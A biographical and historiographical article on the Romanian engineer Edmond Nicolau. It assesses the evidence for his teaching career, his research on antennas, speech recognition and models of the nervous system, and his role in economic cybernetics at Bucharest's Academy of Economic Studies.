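# Edmond Nicolau (1922–1996), Romanian electronics engineer and popular writer on cybernetics

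## Education and teaching career, as the memorial accounts tell them

Edmond Nicolau (1922–1996) was a Romanian radio engineer who taught at the Polytechnic Institute of Bucharest, the country's largest engineering school. He wrote for specialists and the general public about cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book.

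The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which information about a system's output returns to its input so that the system can correct itself. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heater on or off accordingly. It then measures the new temperature and repeats the process. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it will keep warming a room that is already too hot.

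Wiener thought that people who give orders depend on the same feedback loop, since they must hear back whether the other person has understood the order and carried it out. Eufrosina Otlăcan quotes him on this in her centenary article on Nicolau, published in 2022 in *Studii și comunicări/DIS*, a journal of the Romanian Academy's committee for the history and philosophy of science and technology (CRIFST). She also quotes the Romanian engineer Mihai Drăgănescu, who said that cybernetics in a narrow sense dealt with feedback loops, in a broad sense was the same as general systems theory, and for some people meant the whole science of management. The breadth of the subject allowed Nicolau, a specialist in antennas, to move on to models of the nervous system and end up as a dean in a school of economics.

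In the first years of communist rule, cybernetics was suspect in Romania. According to *Communist Cyberaesthetics* (Baghiu and Ferencz-Flatz, 2025), Romanian readers met it in 1948 in a translated article by the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg, who disparaged it as a capitalist science. The hostility faded after Stalin's death in 1953. By about 1960 Marxist philosophers were defending the field, arguing that machines that partly imitated the brain proved materialism right, and that only a socialist economy could automate its factories without mass unemployment. Nicolau joined in, telling a philosophy journal in 1960 that researchers in the field should learn the basics of Marxist-Leninist philosophy to further their own work. In June 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the new party leader, called for the large-scale use of electronic technology in running the economy.

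### The career in order

Nicolau was born on 3 June 1922 in Brăila, a port on the Danube. He went to school there and passed his baccalaureate, the school-leaving examination, at the Nicolae Bălcescu secondary school in 1941. He then studied telecommunications at the Polytechnic and qualified as a radio engineer in 1945. Otlăcan, who gives the dates of both qualifications, says he studied in a "Faculty of Telecommunications", but no such faculty existed yet. According to the history on the Polytechnic's website, UPB, telecommunications had been a department within the Faculty of Electromechanics since 1929. CRIFST's *Sesiunea de primăvară a Diviziei de Istoria Tehnicii* (2022), written by the organisers of a memorial session at the Romanian Academy on 14 April 2022, more accurately refers to the telecommunications "section".

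His first known employer was the telecommunications ministry. Only J. Rose, the editor of the journal *Robotica*, mentions this job, in *Obituary (Professor Edmond Nicolau)* (Rose, 1997), and he doesn't date it. Otlăcan leaves it out and says Nicolau taught at the Polytechnic until the end of his life. None of the memorial accounts gives the dates of his promotions, so these are unknown, as is the year he began to teach. The record is fuller for Drăgănescu, who was seven years younger and also made his career at the Polytechnic. The Romanian Academy's *Membrii secţiei decedaţi* lists him as an assistant in 1951, a lecturer in 1956, an associate professor in 1958 and a professor in 1965.

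Otlăcan names three of the subjects he taught: electrical and electronic measurement, antennas and wave propagation (how aerials send out radio waves and how the waves travel), and neural networks (computing systems made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells). The first two were ordinary parts of a radio engineer's training, unlike the third. She does not date the courses, but he almost certainly taught neural networks late in his career, since the Romanian society for the subject, which he helped to found, dates only from 1987.

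Nicolau supervised the diploma project of Nona Millea, who later wrote on the history of Romanian electronics. According to CRIFST, its subject was a television transmitting station to cover the south of the country between Brăila and Craiova.

Nicolau took his doctorate in engineering in 1969, with a thesis on the design of antenna systems. He finished it twenty-four years after his first degree, whereas Drăgănescu had needed five. By then he held a post at the Academy of Economic Studies (ASE) in Bucharest, and he had spent a good part of his teaching career without the title. The delay does not necessarily reflect on his ability, since according to Otlăcan he studied mathematics and philosophy in the meantime.

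Rose also reports a philosophy degree in 1978, when Nicolau was in his mid-fifties. Otlăcan does not mention it and places his philosophical studies before the doctorate. Both may be right if he studied philosophy for years and took the examinations late.

Nicolau died on 2 September 1996, aged 74.

### Who wrote the accounts

Rose wrote Nicolau's obituary as a friend, calling him "a devoted friend and active collaborator" and a valued member of *Robotica*'s editorial board, and ending with praise for "a veritable Renaissance man in a twentieth century setting". The obituary is one page long and cites no sources. Much of it lists offices, honours and totals, including sixteen countries whose journals had printed Nicolau's papers and nine languages in which his books had appeared. Rose is unlikely to have counted these himself. They look like figures from a curriculum vitae, probably Nicolau's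 own. If so, the obituary is better evidence of how Nicolau presented his career than of the career itself.

That applies less to plain facts such as the ministry job or the philosophy degree. A colleague would have had little reason to invent them, since neither adds much to Nicolau's reputation.

Otlăcan's article has a different weakness. She says before the biography that she is taking the data from the internet, and her footnote leads to the Romanian Wikipedia entry on Nicolau. That part of the article includes the 1941 examination, the 1945 engineering degree, the courses and the 1969 doctorate. Her standing as a professor and member of the committee's history of science division therefore adds no authority to these dates, and her article and the encyclopedia count as one source for them. The journal leaves responsibility for the content to its authors.

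Otlăcan also draws on her own memories of Nicolau, whom she knew from conferences on cybernetics in Oradea, in western Romania, and in Palma de Mallorca. She recalls him in Palma in 1995, photographing the participants in the parks and typing up notes on the conference for the newspapers, and she admired how fast he typed them. Two or three days after 2 September 1996, she attended his funeral in the Orthodox church of a Bucharest cemetery, where his body lay. The date of his death is the best-supported date in his life, since Rose gives it and Otlăcan was at the funeral.

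The session of April 2022 could in principle have settled more, because one speaker, Elena Ilie, had worked from archive documents, but the published summary reproduces none of them. Ilie heads the memorial houses section of the Brăila museum, which keeps an "Edmond Nicolau" room with his furniture and other belongings. Her paper dealt with his literary, musical and social life as well as his science. Most of the other contributions were tributes. Millea sent a paper about him as a man, a teacher and a researcher, and the computer scientist Gheorghe Păun listed him among the roughly seven people of genius he had known.

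### The founding of the Electronics Faculty

Rose writes that Nicolau "founded the Electronics Faculty" at the Polytechnic, but neither the faculty's own history nor the Polytechnic's mentions a founder. The website of the faculty, now called ETTI, dates its start to 1953, with three specialisations: industrial electronics, radiocommunications, and telephony and telegraphy. Two years later it became the Faculty of Electronics and Telecommunications. The Polytechnic's history adds that it began as a branch of the Faculty of Electromechanics, which already had a telecommunications department. It seems more likely that this department was expanded into a faculty than that one man created it.

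Nicolau is also missing from the short list of distinguished teachers in *The Faculty of Electronics, Telecommunications and Information Technology of Bucharest* (Bacivarov, 2023), written for the seventieth anniversary. The list names Tudor Tănăsescu, Gheorghe Cartianu, Alexandru Spătaru, Drăgănescu and Vasile Cătuneanu. Bacivarov acknowledges that the list is incomplete, so the omission proves little by itself, though one would expect a founder to be on it.

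Millea's testimony is stronger evidence, because she had every reason to be generous to her old teacher. In her preface to the sixth volume of *Electronica românească* (2026), the history by Drăgulinescu, Millea and Drăgulănescu, she names the people who created a "school" in each field of Romanian electronics. She credits the school of electronics to Tănăsescu and lists Nicolau under wave propagation, together with the electrical engineer Remus Răduleț. A school in this sense is a tradition of teaching and research, not an administrative unit, so her list does not strictly contradict Rose. But it shows where a former student who knew the field placed Nicolau's contribution, and that placement fits what he taught.

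Victor Croitoru, in his chapter of Filip (2018), *Ştiinţa şi tehnologia informaţiei în România*, gives the same ranking on Drăgănescu's authority, with Tănăsescu as the founder of the Romanian school of electronics and Nicolau as one of fifteen others who influenced its early period. Tănăsescu had trained in radio at the Marconi College in London and was helping to develop Bucharest's first broadcasting station at Băneasa around 1930, when Nicolau was eight.

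Nicolau's age also makes Rose's statement doubtful. In 1953 he was thirty or thirty-one, eight years out of his first degree and sixteen years short of his doctorate. Someone in that position might well have helped to draw up a syllabus or set up a laboratory for the new faculty, and a friend writing a tribute forty years later could easily have described such help as founding it. Neither Otlăcan nor the organisers of the 2022 session make the claim, although both credit him with pressing for a new faculty at ASE. Without a document from 1953 to support it, Rose's statement is best set aside. Nicolau was an early teacher of radio engineering at the Polytechnic and, with Răduleț, a founder of its work on wave propagation.

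### Articles and prizes

Rose credits Nicolau with about 500 journal papers, while Otlăcan gives about 350 articles. Both give seventy books, and neither provides a bibliography. Over the fifty-one years between his engineering degree and his death, the lower figure averages roughly seven articles a year and the higher nearly ten. Both are hard to believe if they cover only research papers. But he also wrote a great deal for the general public. According to Otlăcan, in Palma he was typing his conference notes for eight newspapers, six on Mallorca and two in Romania. An honest count that included such journalism could reach 500. The evidence supports nothing more precise than "several hundred articles, many of them popular."

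The grand prize of the Institut des Hautes Synthèses is the only award that both Rose and Otlăcan list. Otlăcan places the institute in Nice and dates the prize to 1975. She also lists the Traian Vuia Prize of the Romanian Academy in 1974 and a prize from the Systems Research Foundation in 1986. Rose adds an honorary fellowship of the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics and an international prize for culture from a body he identifies only as A.C.M.E.O.R. The institute's prize is not the most impressive of these, because Rose also lists Nicolau as its "Technical International Director", and an award is weaker evidence of wider reputation when the winner holds office in the body that gives it. The same applies to the honorary fellowship, since Nicolau was the World Organisation's director for education. Rose gives no dates for the honours or the offices, however, so Nicolau may have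 taken office after receiving the honours.

The Academy's prize would mean more, since no account gives Nicolau a post there, but Otlăcan's entry for it contains an error. She dates the prize to 1974 and attributes it to the Academy of the "R.P. Române", the Romanian People's Republic, a name the country had dropped in 1965 when it became the Socialist Republic of Romania. Her own bibliography uses the later form, "RSR", for a book that the Academy's press published in 1979. Either Nicolau won the prize before 1965 and the year is wrong, or he won it in 1974 and she used the old name out of habit or copied it from her source. The prize's history doesn't settle the date, because the prize outlasted both names and Academia Română still has a Traian Vuia Prize among its awards for the technical sciences. Getting the name wrong is perhaps the easier mistake for someone who had lived under both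 republics, so 1974 may be right, but only the Academy's own list of winners could confirm it.

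## Research on antennas, speech machines and the nervous system

Historians credit Nicolau with three pieces of technical work from the 1960s: a method for proving theorems, machines that produced and recognised speech, and a doctoral thesis on antennas. The evidence for each is a sentence or two written decades later. Rose's *Obituary (Professor Edmond Nicolau)* lists Nicolau's offices and honours at length but mentions none of the three. His papers on the nervous system are easier to trace, but they date from the last decade of his life.

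### The thesis on antenna synthesis

The 1969 thesis was titled "Sinteza sistemelor radiante" ("The synthesis of radiating systems"). Otlăcan gives the title, which she took from Romanian Wikipedia, in her article in the CRIFST journal, but does not describe the contents. The title is still informative because "synthesis" has a definite meaning in antenna engineering.

An engineer who knows an antenna's shape and currents can calculate how strongly it radiates in each direction. Antenna synthesis is the reverse problem of finding the arrangement and currents that produce a wanted radiation pattern, such as a strong signal towards a city and none towards a foreign station on the same frequency. This is usually harder because a wanted pattern may have no exact solution or several.

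A small example, which is not taken from the thesis, illustrates the problem. Two equal antenna elements stand half a wavelength apart. The first carries a current of 1 and the second a current a, where a is a complex number whose size gives the relative strength of the second current and whose angle gives its phase, meaning how far it runs ahead of the first. For a distant receiver at angle θ from the line through the elements, one wave has a shorter path than the other, and the difference in phase is π cos θ. The combined signal is

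1 + a·exp(jπ cos θ),

where j is the square root of −1.

With a = 1, the two elements carry identical currents. At 90° the paths are equal, so the two waves add up and the signal has its greatest strength, 2. Along the axis the paths differ by half a wavelength, so the second term is −1 and the waves cancel.

If the station to be protected lies at 60°, the cosine is ½, so the exponential becomes exp(jπ/2), which equals j. The signal vanishes if 1 + aj = 0, which gives a = j. The second element therefore needs a current of the same strength as before, shifted in phase by 90°.

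Creating the new zero also changes the signal in other directions. The strongest signal moves from 90° to 120°, the signal at 90° drops from 2 to about 1.4, and the antenna now radiates along its axis, where it radiated nothing before. One adjustable current can place one zero, which then determines the rest of the pattern. A third element would allow a second zero, and a row of N equally spaced elements allows up to N − 1. Practical design is harder because each element also disturbs the currents in its neighbours.

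It is not known whether Nicolau found a new method for such problems, improved an old one or applied a known one to a particular kind of station. The thesis shows that he was still working on antennas at the end of the 1960s, when he already held a post in economic cybernetics.

### The 1960 method for theorems

Ștefan Iancu wrote in a 2010 history of information technology that Romanian research in artificial intelligence began in 1960, when Nicolau conceived a method for automatically establishing theorems of Boolean logic. Otlăcan quotes the passage. Iancu knew the institutions well. He was scientific secretary of the Academy's information science section from 1992 to 2013, according to Filip (2021) in *O secție de „Știința și tehnologia informației“ la Academia Română*. But he was writing fifty years after the event, and in the passage he neither names a paper nor describes the method.

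Boolean logic deals with statements that are either true or false, and with ways of joining them by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A theorem in this logic is a combination that is true whether its parts are true or false, such as "if p, and p implies q, then q". Since p and q can each be true or false, there are four cases to check. "p implies q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

| p | q | p implies q | p, and p implies q | if p, and p implies q, then q |
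|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | true |

The last column is true throughout, so the formula is a theorem. Filling in the table takes no insight, so a machine can do it. The difficulty is the number of cases, which doubles with every added statement. Ten statements give 1,024 rows and twenty give more than a million.

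Algebra is a shorter way to check the formula than a table. "p implies q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", and joining this to p with "and" gives "p and q". The whole formula then becomes "if p and q, then q", which is plainly true. Nicolau's method may have worked through cases, simplified formulas in this way, or even generated new theorems instead of checking given ones, since the Romanian word *stabilire* (establishing) could cover all three. The method cannot be determined without the original paper.

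It is also unclear whether the method ever ran on a computer, since Iancu says only that Nicolau "conceived" it. Filip records that Romania's first electronic computer, CIFA-1, had been fully operational since 1957, so some hardware did exist.

Hao Wang's *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes how an IBM 704 computer proved 220 theorems of this kind in three minutes. Wang aimed to prove all of the nearly 400 purely logical theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Many of these theorems belong to a richer logic that also handles "all" and "some", where a finite table of cases is not enough in general. A method limited to Boolean logic could have been new in Romania in 1960, but it addressed the easier part of a problem on which researchers abroad had already made substantial progress.

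Even within Romania, Iancu's starting date is open to dispute. Horia-Nicolai Teodorescu, who covered the early years of artificial intelligence in Filip's 2018 volume, says only that the field began in the 1960s. He traces it to cybernetics and mathematics. His account of the mathematical side starts with Grigore Moisil, who had been developing logics with more than two truth values since 1938. Teodorescu names Nicolau as a leading figure in cybernetics and cites his work on vowels and linguistics, but does not mention a method for proving theorems. Iancu's sentence supports, at most, the claim that Nicolau was one of the first Romanians to think about automatic proof.

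### Speech machines and information theory

The evidence for the speech machines is better, because two accounts mention such work in the same year. In the passage Otlăcan quotes, Iancu dates the first machines for speaking and for recognising speech to 1963 and credits them to Nicolau, I. Weber and Șt. Gavăt. He must mean the first in Romania, because Fry says in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a survey from the beginning of the 1960s, that communication engineers had been working on the problem for fifteen or twenty years.

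The other account, more modest and more precise, is by Inge Gavăț and Corneliu Burileanu, who both worked on speech technology in Bucharest and wrote the chapter on it in Filip's volume. They say the 1963 system recognised vowels. They do not name its builders, and credit it jointly to research at the Academy's institute of phonetics, the Military Technical Academy, and the Polytechnic, where Nicolau coordinated the work. The same groups produced a vocoder in 1971, a recogniser of spoken digits in 1974 and a synthesiser for fixed texts in 1978. A vocoder measures the strength of speech in several frequency bands and sends those measurements instead of the sound, so that a receiver can rebuild the voice. This can reduce the amount of information sent and makes speech easier to encrypt.

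Vowels were a sensible place to start. The throat and mouth strengthen certain frequencies, known as formants, and each vowel has its own combination of them. In a typical man's voice the first two formants lie near 300 and 2,300 hertz for "ee", near 300 and 900 for "oo", and near 700 and 1,100 for "ah". The first formant alone would not distinguish "ee" from "oo", but the second separates them easily. A speaker can also hold a vowel steady, so the machine does not have to detect where one sound ends and the next begins, as it must with words.

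Gavăț and Burileanu say that all these devices used analogue processing and circuits built from separate components. A machine of that type could pass the voice through electrical filters, measure how much energy came through each, and light a lamp for the vowel whose pattern matched best. There is no record of whether the 1963 machine worked exactly like this.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the speaking machine, which Iancu dates to 1963, whereas Gavăț and Burileanu list no synthesiser before 1978. Both may be right if the earlier machine produced only single sounds, which takes little more than a buzzer and a few filters, and the later one produced whole phrases. Gavăț and Burileanu's list deserves more weight because they worked in the field and say what each device could do. Based on their list, 1963 is a fairly safe date for a vowel recogniser but a doubtful one for anything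 that could be called a talking machine.

Neither account has information on how well the machines worked, such as error rates, how many vowels the recogniser distinguished or how many speakers tried it. The range of speakers is particularly important because formants differ between men, women and children, and a circuit tuned to its builder's voice may fail on other people's. Nicolau's own description of this work is most likely to be in *Achievements in Rumanian cybernetics research* (1968), a translation of an article he published in the newspaper *Munca* on 29 December 1967. The Joint Publications Research Service, a US government office that translated foreign publications for official use, issued the translation less than two months later. It is only about four leaves long, so it probably has little technical detail.

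Nicolau kept up his interest in speech. Teodorescu lists two of his papers in linguistics journals: one from 1962 on language and strategy, and "On Vowels' Structure", which appeared in the *Revue roumaine de linguistique* in 1982. Nicolau also co-wrote a textbook on mathematical linguistics.

Nicolau has no traceable papers on information theory, the mathematical study of how much information a message carries. Teodorescu credits the work in that field to Mariana Beliș, another Romanian working between cybernetics and artificial intelligence. In 1968 she and Silviu Guiașu published a measure of information that accounted for how useful a message was as well as how improbable. Nicolau very likely knew the theory, which was central to cybernetics, but there is no evidence that he added to it.

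### Models of the nervous system

Nicolau's reputation as a researcher rests mainly on neurocybernetics, which describes the nervous system in terms of signals, control and feedback. Petcu (2023), in *Consideraţii asupra ciberneticii. Contribuţii româneşti*, writes that he was known internationally for proposing cybernetic models of the nervous system, but she does not describe any of them. She also calls him a promoter of medical cybernetics and a founder of the Romanian neural networks society, in almost the same words Otlăcan used in the same journal a year earlier. The two passages very likely come from one source, so Petcu's adds little independent support.

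Nicolau did this work with Constantin Bălăceanu-Stolnici (1923–2023), a neurologist who worked in Bucharest hospitals from 1949 to 1974. The two had already written the popular book *Cibernetica* together. Their most substantial joint work on the brain seems to be *Les fondements cybernétiques de l'activité nerveuse* (1971), a 163-page book on the cybernetic foundations of nervous activity. It appeared in Paris as the twelfth monograph in a series from the college of medicine of the Paris hospitals. Its place in that series suggests that the publisher expected doctors to read it, and is better evidence of Nicolau's standing abroad than most of the honours in his obituary.

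It is unclear how the two men divided the work. Petcu lists the book among Bălăceanu-Stolnici's writings without mentioning Nicolau, and says that Bălăceanu-Stolnici was the first to bring cybernetic concepts into Romanian neurophysiology. Bălăceanu-Stolnici also carried on without Nicolau. *The Fundamental Theses of Neuro- and Psychocybernetics (Neurocybernetics)* (Bălăceanu and Dona, 1974) sets out eight theses as a framework for a theory of the nervous system. The neurologist seems to have led on the theory of the brain, though an engineer would have been useful to him for the treatment of signals and circuits.

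The best-known early model of this kind dates from 1943, when the Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough signals reach it. A cell with two inputs that each count 1 when active computes "and" if it needs a total of 2 to fire, and "or" if it needs only 1. In a later version of the model, some inputs can count as −1, so a single cell can even represent "p implies q". If q counts 1, p counts −1, and the cell fires when the total is 0 or more, it stays silent only when p is active and q is not, which is the one false case in the table above. Networks of such cells can evaluate any formula of Boolean logic, so a man interested in automatic proof had an obvious reason to be interested in neurons.

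Feedback gives these networks a memory. A cell whose output returns to its own input can go on firing after the original signal has stopped, so it has two stable states, on and off. In 1989 Nicolau wrote a three-page paper with A. T. Murgan, M. A. Pascadi and M. V. Pascadi on the phase portrait of a system with several stable states, a map showing which state the system will move towards from each starting point. Teodorescu cites the paper in Filip's volume as work on chaotic dynamics, in which a system never settles down, but its title mentions only multistability.

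Nicolau's later papers on the brain, which he wrote alone for the journal *Kybernetes*, are much more general. In *Cognition and Cybernetics* (1988), he compared the human nervous system with computer systems because both must receive, process and interpret information. In *Is Neurocybernetics to be Believed?* (1991), he set out to explain all neural and even mental phenomena in cybernetic terms. He proposed models of single neurons and networks of neurons, then turned to creativity, language and social integration.

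Going from a threshold cell to a model of social integration is a very long step. The threshold cell model gives a definite prediction of when the cell will fire, which a physiologist can test with an electrode, but a model of social integration can't be tested until someone defines what would count as a measurement.

Nicolau took the comparison with computers furthest in *Remarks on Scientific Creativity Considered as a Cybernetic Process* (1994), where he treated the central nervous system as a data-processing system. It had an operating system, a monitor, a part that processes knowledge, and two models, one of language and one of the universe. He used this scheme to discuss how scientists have ideas, and argued that scientific creativity includes small advances in a particular area as well as great ones.

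The scheme is a reasonable list of things a mind has to do. Showing that the brain is organised this way would require evidence that the parts are separate, such as patients who had lost the "monitor" but kept the model of language. Nicolau's summaries of the three papers mention no patients, experiments or simulations, and his models are best read as analogies that might guide research. He did follow the experimental side of the subject, at least as a reader, and in 1984 he reviewed *Problemy Neirokibernetiki (Neurocybernetics Problems)*, a Soviet collection edited by A. B. Kogan, for Rose's journal *Robotica*.

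## Posts in economic cybernetics and in international societies

Nicolau held his highest university posts in economics, although his known degrees were in engineering and philosophy. Rose, in his *Obituary (Professor Edmond Nicolau)*, and Otlăcan, in the CRIFST journal, both say he was the first dean of ASE's faculty of economic cybernetics and held a directorship at its computing centre. ASE's own histories and the state's plans for computing provide a partial check on these claims.

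### Why planners wanted cybernetics

In a market, a shortage of coal raises its price, which encourages mines to dig more and customers to use less. Planners in socialist economies fixed most prices themselves, so they had to calculate in advance how much each industry would need from the others.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a plan calls for 95 tonnes of steel for builders. Each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in tools and rails. If x is the output of steel and y the output of coal, then

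x = 95 + 0.1y

y = 0.5x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.95x = 95, so x is 100 and y is 50. If the planners had ordered only 95 tonnes of steel, the mines would have used 4.75 of them, leaving too little for the builders.

The arithmetic grows roughly as the cube of the number of goods. Ten such equations take a few hundred multiplications by the usual method, and a thousand take more than 300 million. Clerks with desk calculators could solve ten equations but not a thousand.

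Even a correct plan goes wrong when a mine floods or a harvest fails. In cybernetic terms, the plan is a command, the factory's report is feedback, and the revised plan is the correction. If the report arrives three months late, planners may order extra coal after the mine has recovered. Computers could shorten the delay, but they could do nothing about false reports, which managers had good reason to send because they had targets to meet.

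### From a teaching section to a faculty

Bucharest's economics school introduced subjects covering cybernetics and new computing techniques in the 1950s, according to a volume of archive documents (ASE, 2024). *A Short History of the Bucharest University of Economic Studies* (Năstase and Roşca, 2013) reports that the school became the Institute for Economic Sciences in 1958 and set up a department for economic and statistical computing that year. In 1963 it added a Centre of Economic Calculation and Economic Cybernetics.

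A teaching section followed in 1964. *Professor Mihai Drăgănescu and The Birth of The Romanian I&CT Sector* (Filip, 2020) includes "cybernetics" in the section's name. Năstase and Roşca call it only "Mechanization and Automation of Economic Calculation", one of six specialisations in the Faculty of General Economics, and say economic cybernetics was added in 1967. Their name for it is probably right, because they drew on the school's archives.

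The national computing programme came a year after Ceaușescu called for electronics in economic management. According to Filip, more than a hundred specialists, academics and officials debated a draft on 15–17 May 1967, and the programme is dated 21 June. Romania then had about thirty computers, or 1.6 per million people, compared with 10 per million in Greece, 22 in Italy and 46 in West Germany.

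The programme had three aims: to equip the economy with computers, to build up research, production and maintenance at home, and to train staff. It estimated that by 1970 the country would need at least 100 analysts, 450 programmers, 400 engineers and technicians, and 400 operators. It also called for an economic cybernetics section at the Institute for Economic Sciences, with an important place for computers in its teaching.

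The government created the Faculty of Economic Calculation and Economic Cybernetics by decision no. 2365 of 20 September 1967, according to Filip's foreword to his 2018 volume. The institute took the name ASE that year. The new faculty took over the existing specialisations in mechanised calculation and statistics and added economic cybernetics. Most full-time students at ASE finished in four years, but those in cybernetics or mechanised calculation needed five. They studied computing equipment and advanced mathematics, and ASE's curricula also kept political economy and scientific socialism.

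The change also enlarged the mathematics department. ASE's (2021) history of the department lists new subjects such as linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, and the theories of queues, stocks and games. The state assigned thirteen mathematics graduates to the department in 1969 and 1970, and by 1971–72 it had more than forty teachers. Some of the new courses were short-lived, for what the department's historian calls economic and financial reasons.

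### Dean and director

Nicolau's name appears in the 1967 programme. Filip lists him and Vincențiu Dumitru under the Centre for Economic Calculation and Cybernetics, in the team that reported on the use of computers and the organisation of computing centres. This is good evidence that Nicolau worked at the centre by 1967 and that the state wanted his advice on running computing centres. The list gives no job titles, so it does not show that he was the director.

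Drăgănescu was on the five-member team that combined the reports, but Nicolau was not. Nicolau was also not on the team that dealt with training, which is the more likely source of the proposal for a cybernetics section. Its members included Ludovic Tövissi of the Institute for Economic Sciences and Dragoș Vaida of Nicolau's centre.

The memorial accounts differ on his post there. Otlăcan calls him the first director of ASE's computing centre, from 1966 to 1968, while Rose calls him its scientific director. These may be different posts, since a scientific director can serve under a general one. The centre was already three years old in 1966, so either someone else ran it before Nicolau or Otlăcan means a separate computing unit that opened that year. The safest conclusion is that Nicolau held a senior post at the centre around 1967.

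The government established the faculty, largely out of courses that the school already taught, after a national programme had called for something similar. Rose writes that Nicolau "established" it, but Otlăcan's more modest claim, that it came about partly because of his insistence, is more believable. As an engineer at the centre who was advising the state on computing, he was well placed to press for it.

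The deanship is harder to check. Năstase and Roşca name no dean in their account of the founding, and the Department of Economic Cybernetics' *History*, a short web page that dates the department to 1967, names neither a dean nor a founder. These omissions do not count against Nicolau, because both accounts describe structures and courses and name hardly anyone.

Nicolau's lack of a doctorate in 1967 and his continuing career at the Polytechnic are weak objections to the deanship. Lacking a doctorate was common at ASE, where even in 1971–72 only two members of the mathematics department had a doctorate in mathematics. According to ASE's history of the department, professors from other institutions also held second jobs there fairly often in those years.

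It is reasonable to accept what Rose and Otlăcan say about the deanship, because a deanship is a specific post and harder to exaggerate than a claim to have founded something. But the histories of the founding do not confirm it. An appointment order would settle the matter, and one should exist, because the education law of 1948 gave the ministry the power to appoint deans.

### The part of Manea Mănescu

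The economist Manea Mănescu, who was prime minister from 1974 to 1979, has a better-documented role in economic cybernetics than Nicolau. *Structura Raportului de evaluare externă de progres* (2026), from the national quality agency ARACIS, lists him first among the doctoral supervisors who worked in the faculty's fields after 1967. Nicolau is not among the eight people it names, though the list ends with "and others". Supervisors mattered because they trained the next generation of teachers, and Nicolau was poorly placed to do this at first because he did not yet have a doctorate himself.

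Mănescu's *Preocupări actuale în pregătirea economiştilor* (1968), published in the journal *Probleme economice* a year after the faculty opened, discussed the training of economists. He later published a book on cybernetics and its applications in economics (1982) and another on the subject in German (1983). The library catalogue EconBiz also lists a history of ASE from 1913 to 1983 under his name. The index of Filip's 2018 volume lists eight pages on Mănescu in the chapter on economic informatics, and two on Nicolau.

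Some of Mănescu's prominence must reflect his rank, since few colleagues would have left a prime minister off a list. His rank also helped the field, which needed money, posts and imported machines. Most plausibly, Mănescu gave economic cybernetics political protection and a place within economics, while Nicolau supplied technical knowledge in the early years. The documents contain no evidence that Nicolau led the field at ASE after the 1960s.

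### State bodies and the neural networks society

Nicolau's role is clear in only one state body, the drafting team of 1967. Academia Română says the computing programme was carried out from 1967 to 1985, and Filip credits Drăgănescu with leading the design of the whole sector. Early results included a computer factory, a research institute for informatics and regional data-processing centres. Filip mentions no role for Nicolau in any of them.

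His role in the Romanian Academy's cybernetics commission is still less certain. Neither Rose nor Otlăcan says that he held office in it. Otlăcan recalls that people from the meetings of "the cybernetics commissions", which she does not identify, attended his funeral. This suggests that Nicolau went to such meetings, but not that he chaired or organised them.

Otlăcan says Nicolau helped to found the Romanian neural networks society. The date given for its founding, 1987, is early but possible. Interest in neural networks had revived abroad in the mid-1980s, and the International Neural Network Society also began that year. In Romania, according to Horia-Nicolai Teodorescu in Filip's volume, the first journal devoted wholly to artificial intelligence appeared only in 1991. Rose leaves the society out of his long list of Nicolau's offices, perhaps because he was listing international bodies.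 The claim fits Nicolau's interests, but a founding document would make it much more certain.

### International offices

Rose is the source for nearly all of Nicolau's positions in societies outside the universities.

| Body | Nicolau's position |
|---|---|
| World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics | Director for education |
| Association Internationale de Cybernétique | Member of the administrative council |
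| Institut des Hautes Synthèses | Technical international director |
| Academy of Cybernetics Odobleja | Vice-president |
| New York Academy of Sciences | Member |
| Balkan Union for Fuzzy Systems and AI | Honorary member |
| Cultural Association for Friendship Romania–Israel | Vice-president |

Rose gives no dates for any of these. The first cannot be earlier than 1969, when Rose founded the World Organisation, so one of Nicolau's most prominent posts abroad was in an organisation founded by the friend who wrote his obituary. His connection with the Association Internationale de Cybernétique, based in Namur, Belgium, is better evidence of a wider reputation. Membership of the New York Academy of Sciences is weak evidence, because people could join by paying a subscription.

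Besides his place at *Robotica*, Nicolau sat on the editorial boards of *Kybernetes*, *Cybernetica* and the *Revue Internationale de Systémique*. *Kybernetes*, the World Organisation's journal, published his late papers on the brain. He was therefore publishing among colleagues, and the papers are little evidence of his standing with neurologists.

Rose and Otlăcan both report that Nicolau was invited to lecture in France, Germany, Britain, Mexico and the Soviet Union or its successor states, and Rose adds Italy and Switzerland. Neither gives a year or names a host university.

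### Odobleja and the origin of cybernetics

Nicolau was vice-president of the academy named after Ștefan Odobleja (1902–1978), a Romanian military doctor. Odobleja's *Psychologie consonantiste* came out in Paris in 1938–39, about ten years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*. His supporters see an early form of feedback in his "law of reversibility", by which an effect can act back on its cause.

Romanian authors differ in how much they claim for him. *Centrul de Calcul al Universității din București (CCUB)*, an article on Bucharest University's computing centre, makes the strongest claim, that "Cybernetics was created in Romania (1938–1939)". Filip calls him a forerunner of generalised cybernetics. Gheorghe M. Ștefan, whom Otlăcan quotes, argues that the book was the first anywhere to press for the general principles that Wiener's book later established as cybernetic, but accepts that, by consensus,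 Wiener's book founded the science.

Engineers had used feedback long before Wiener or Odobleja, and James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical analysis of engine governors in 1868. The case for Wiener is that he joined feedback to a statistical theory of messages, which he had developed partly through wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft. He also named the field and worked with physiologists and engineers who took it up. Odobleja offered broad principles for psychology and other sciences, but his book did not give rise to a research field before Wiener's appeared. Being early makes Odobleja a forerunner, but to call him the creator of cybernetics, one would have to show that later researchers built on his work or that his principles could do what Wiener's mathematics did.

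Nicolau's own view is hard to determine. In 1979 the Romanian Academy's press published a collective volume on Romanian forerunners of cybernetics, with chapters on Odobleja, D. Danielopolu and one other person. Otlăcan does not list Nicolau among the chapter authors, although Nicolau's collaborator Bălăceanu-Stolnici helped to write about Danielopolu.

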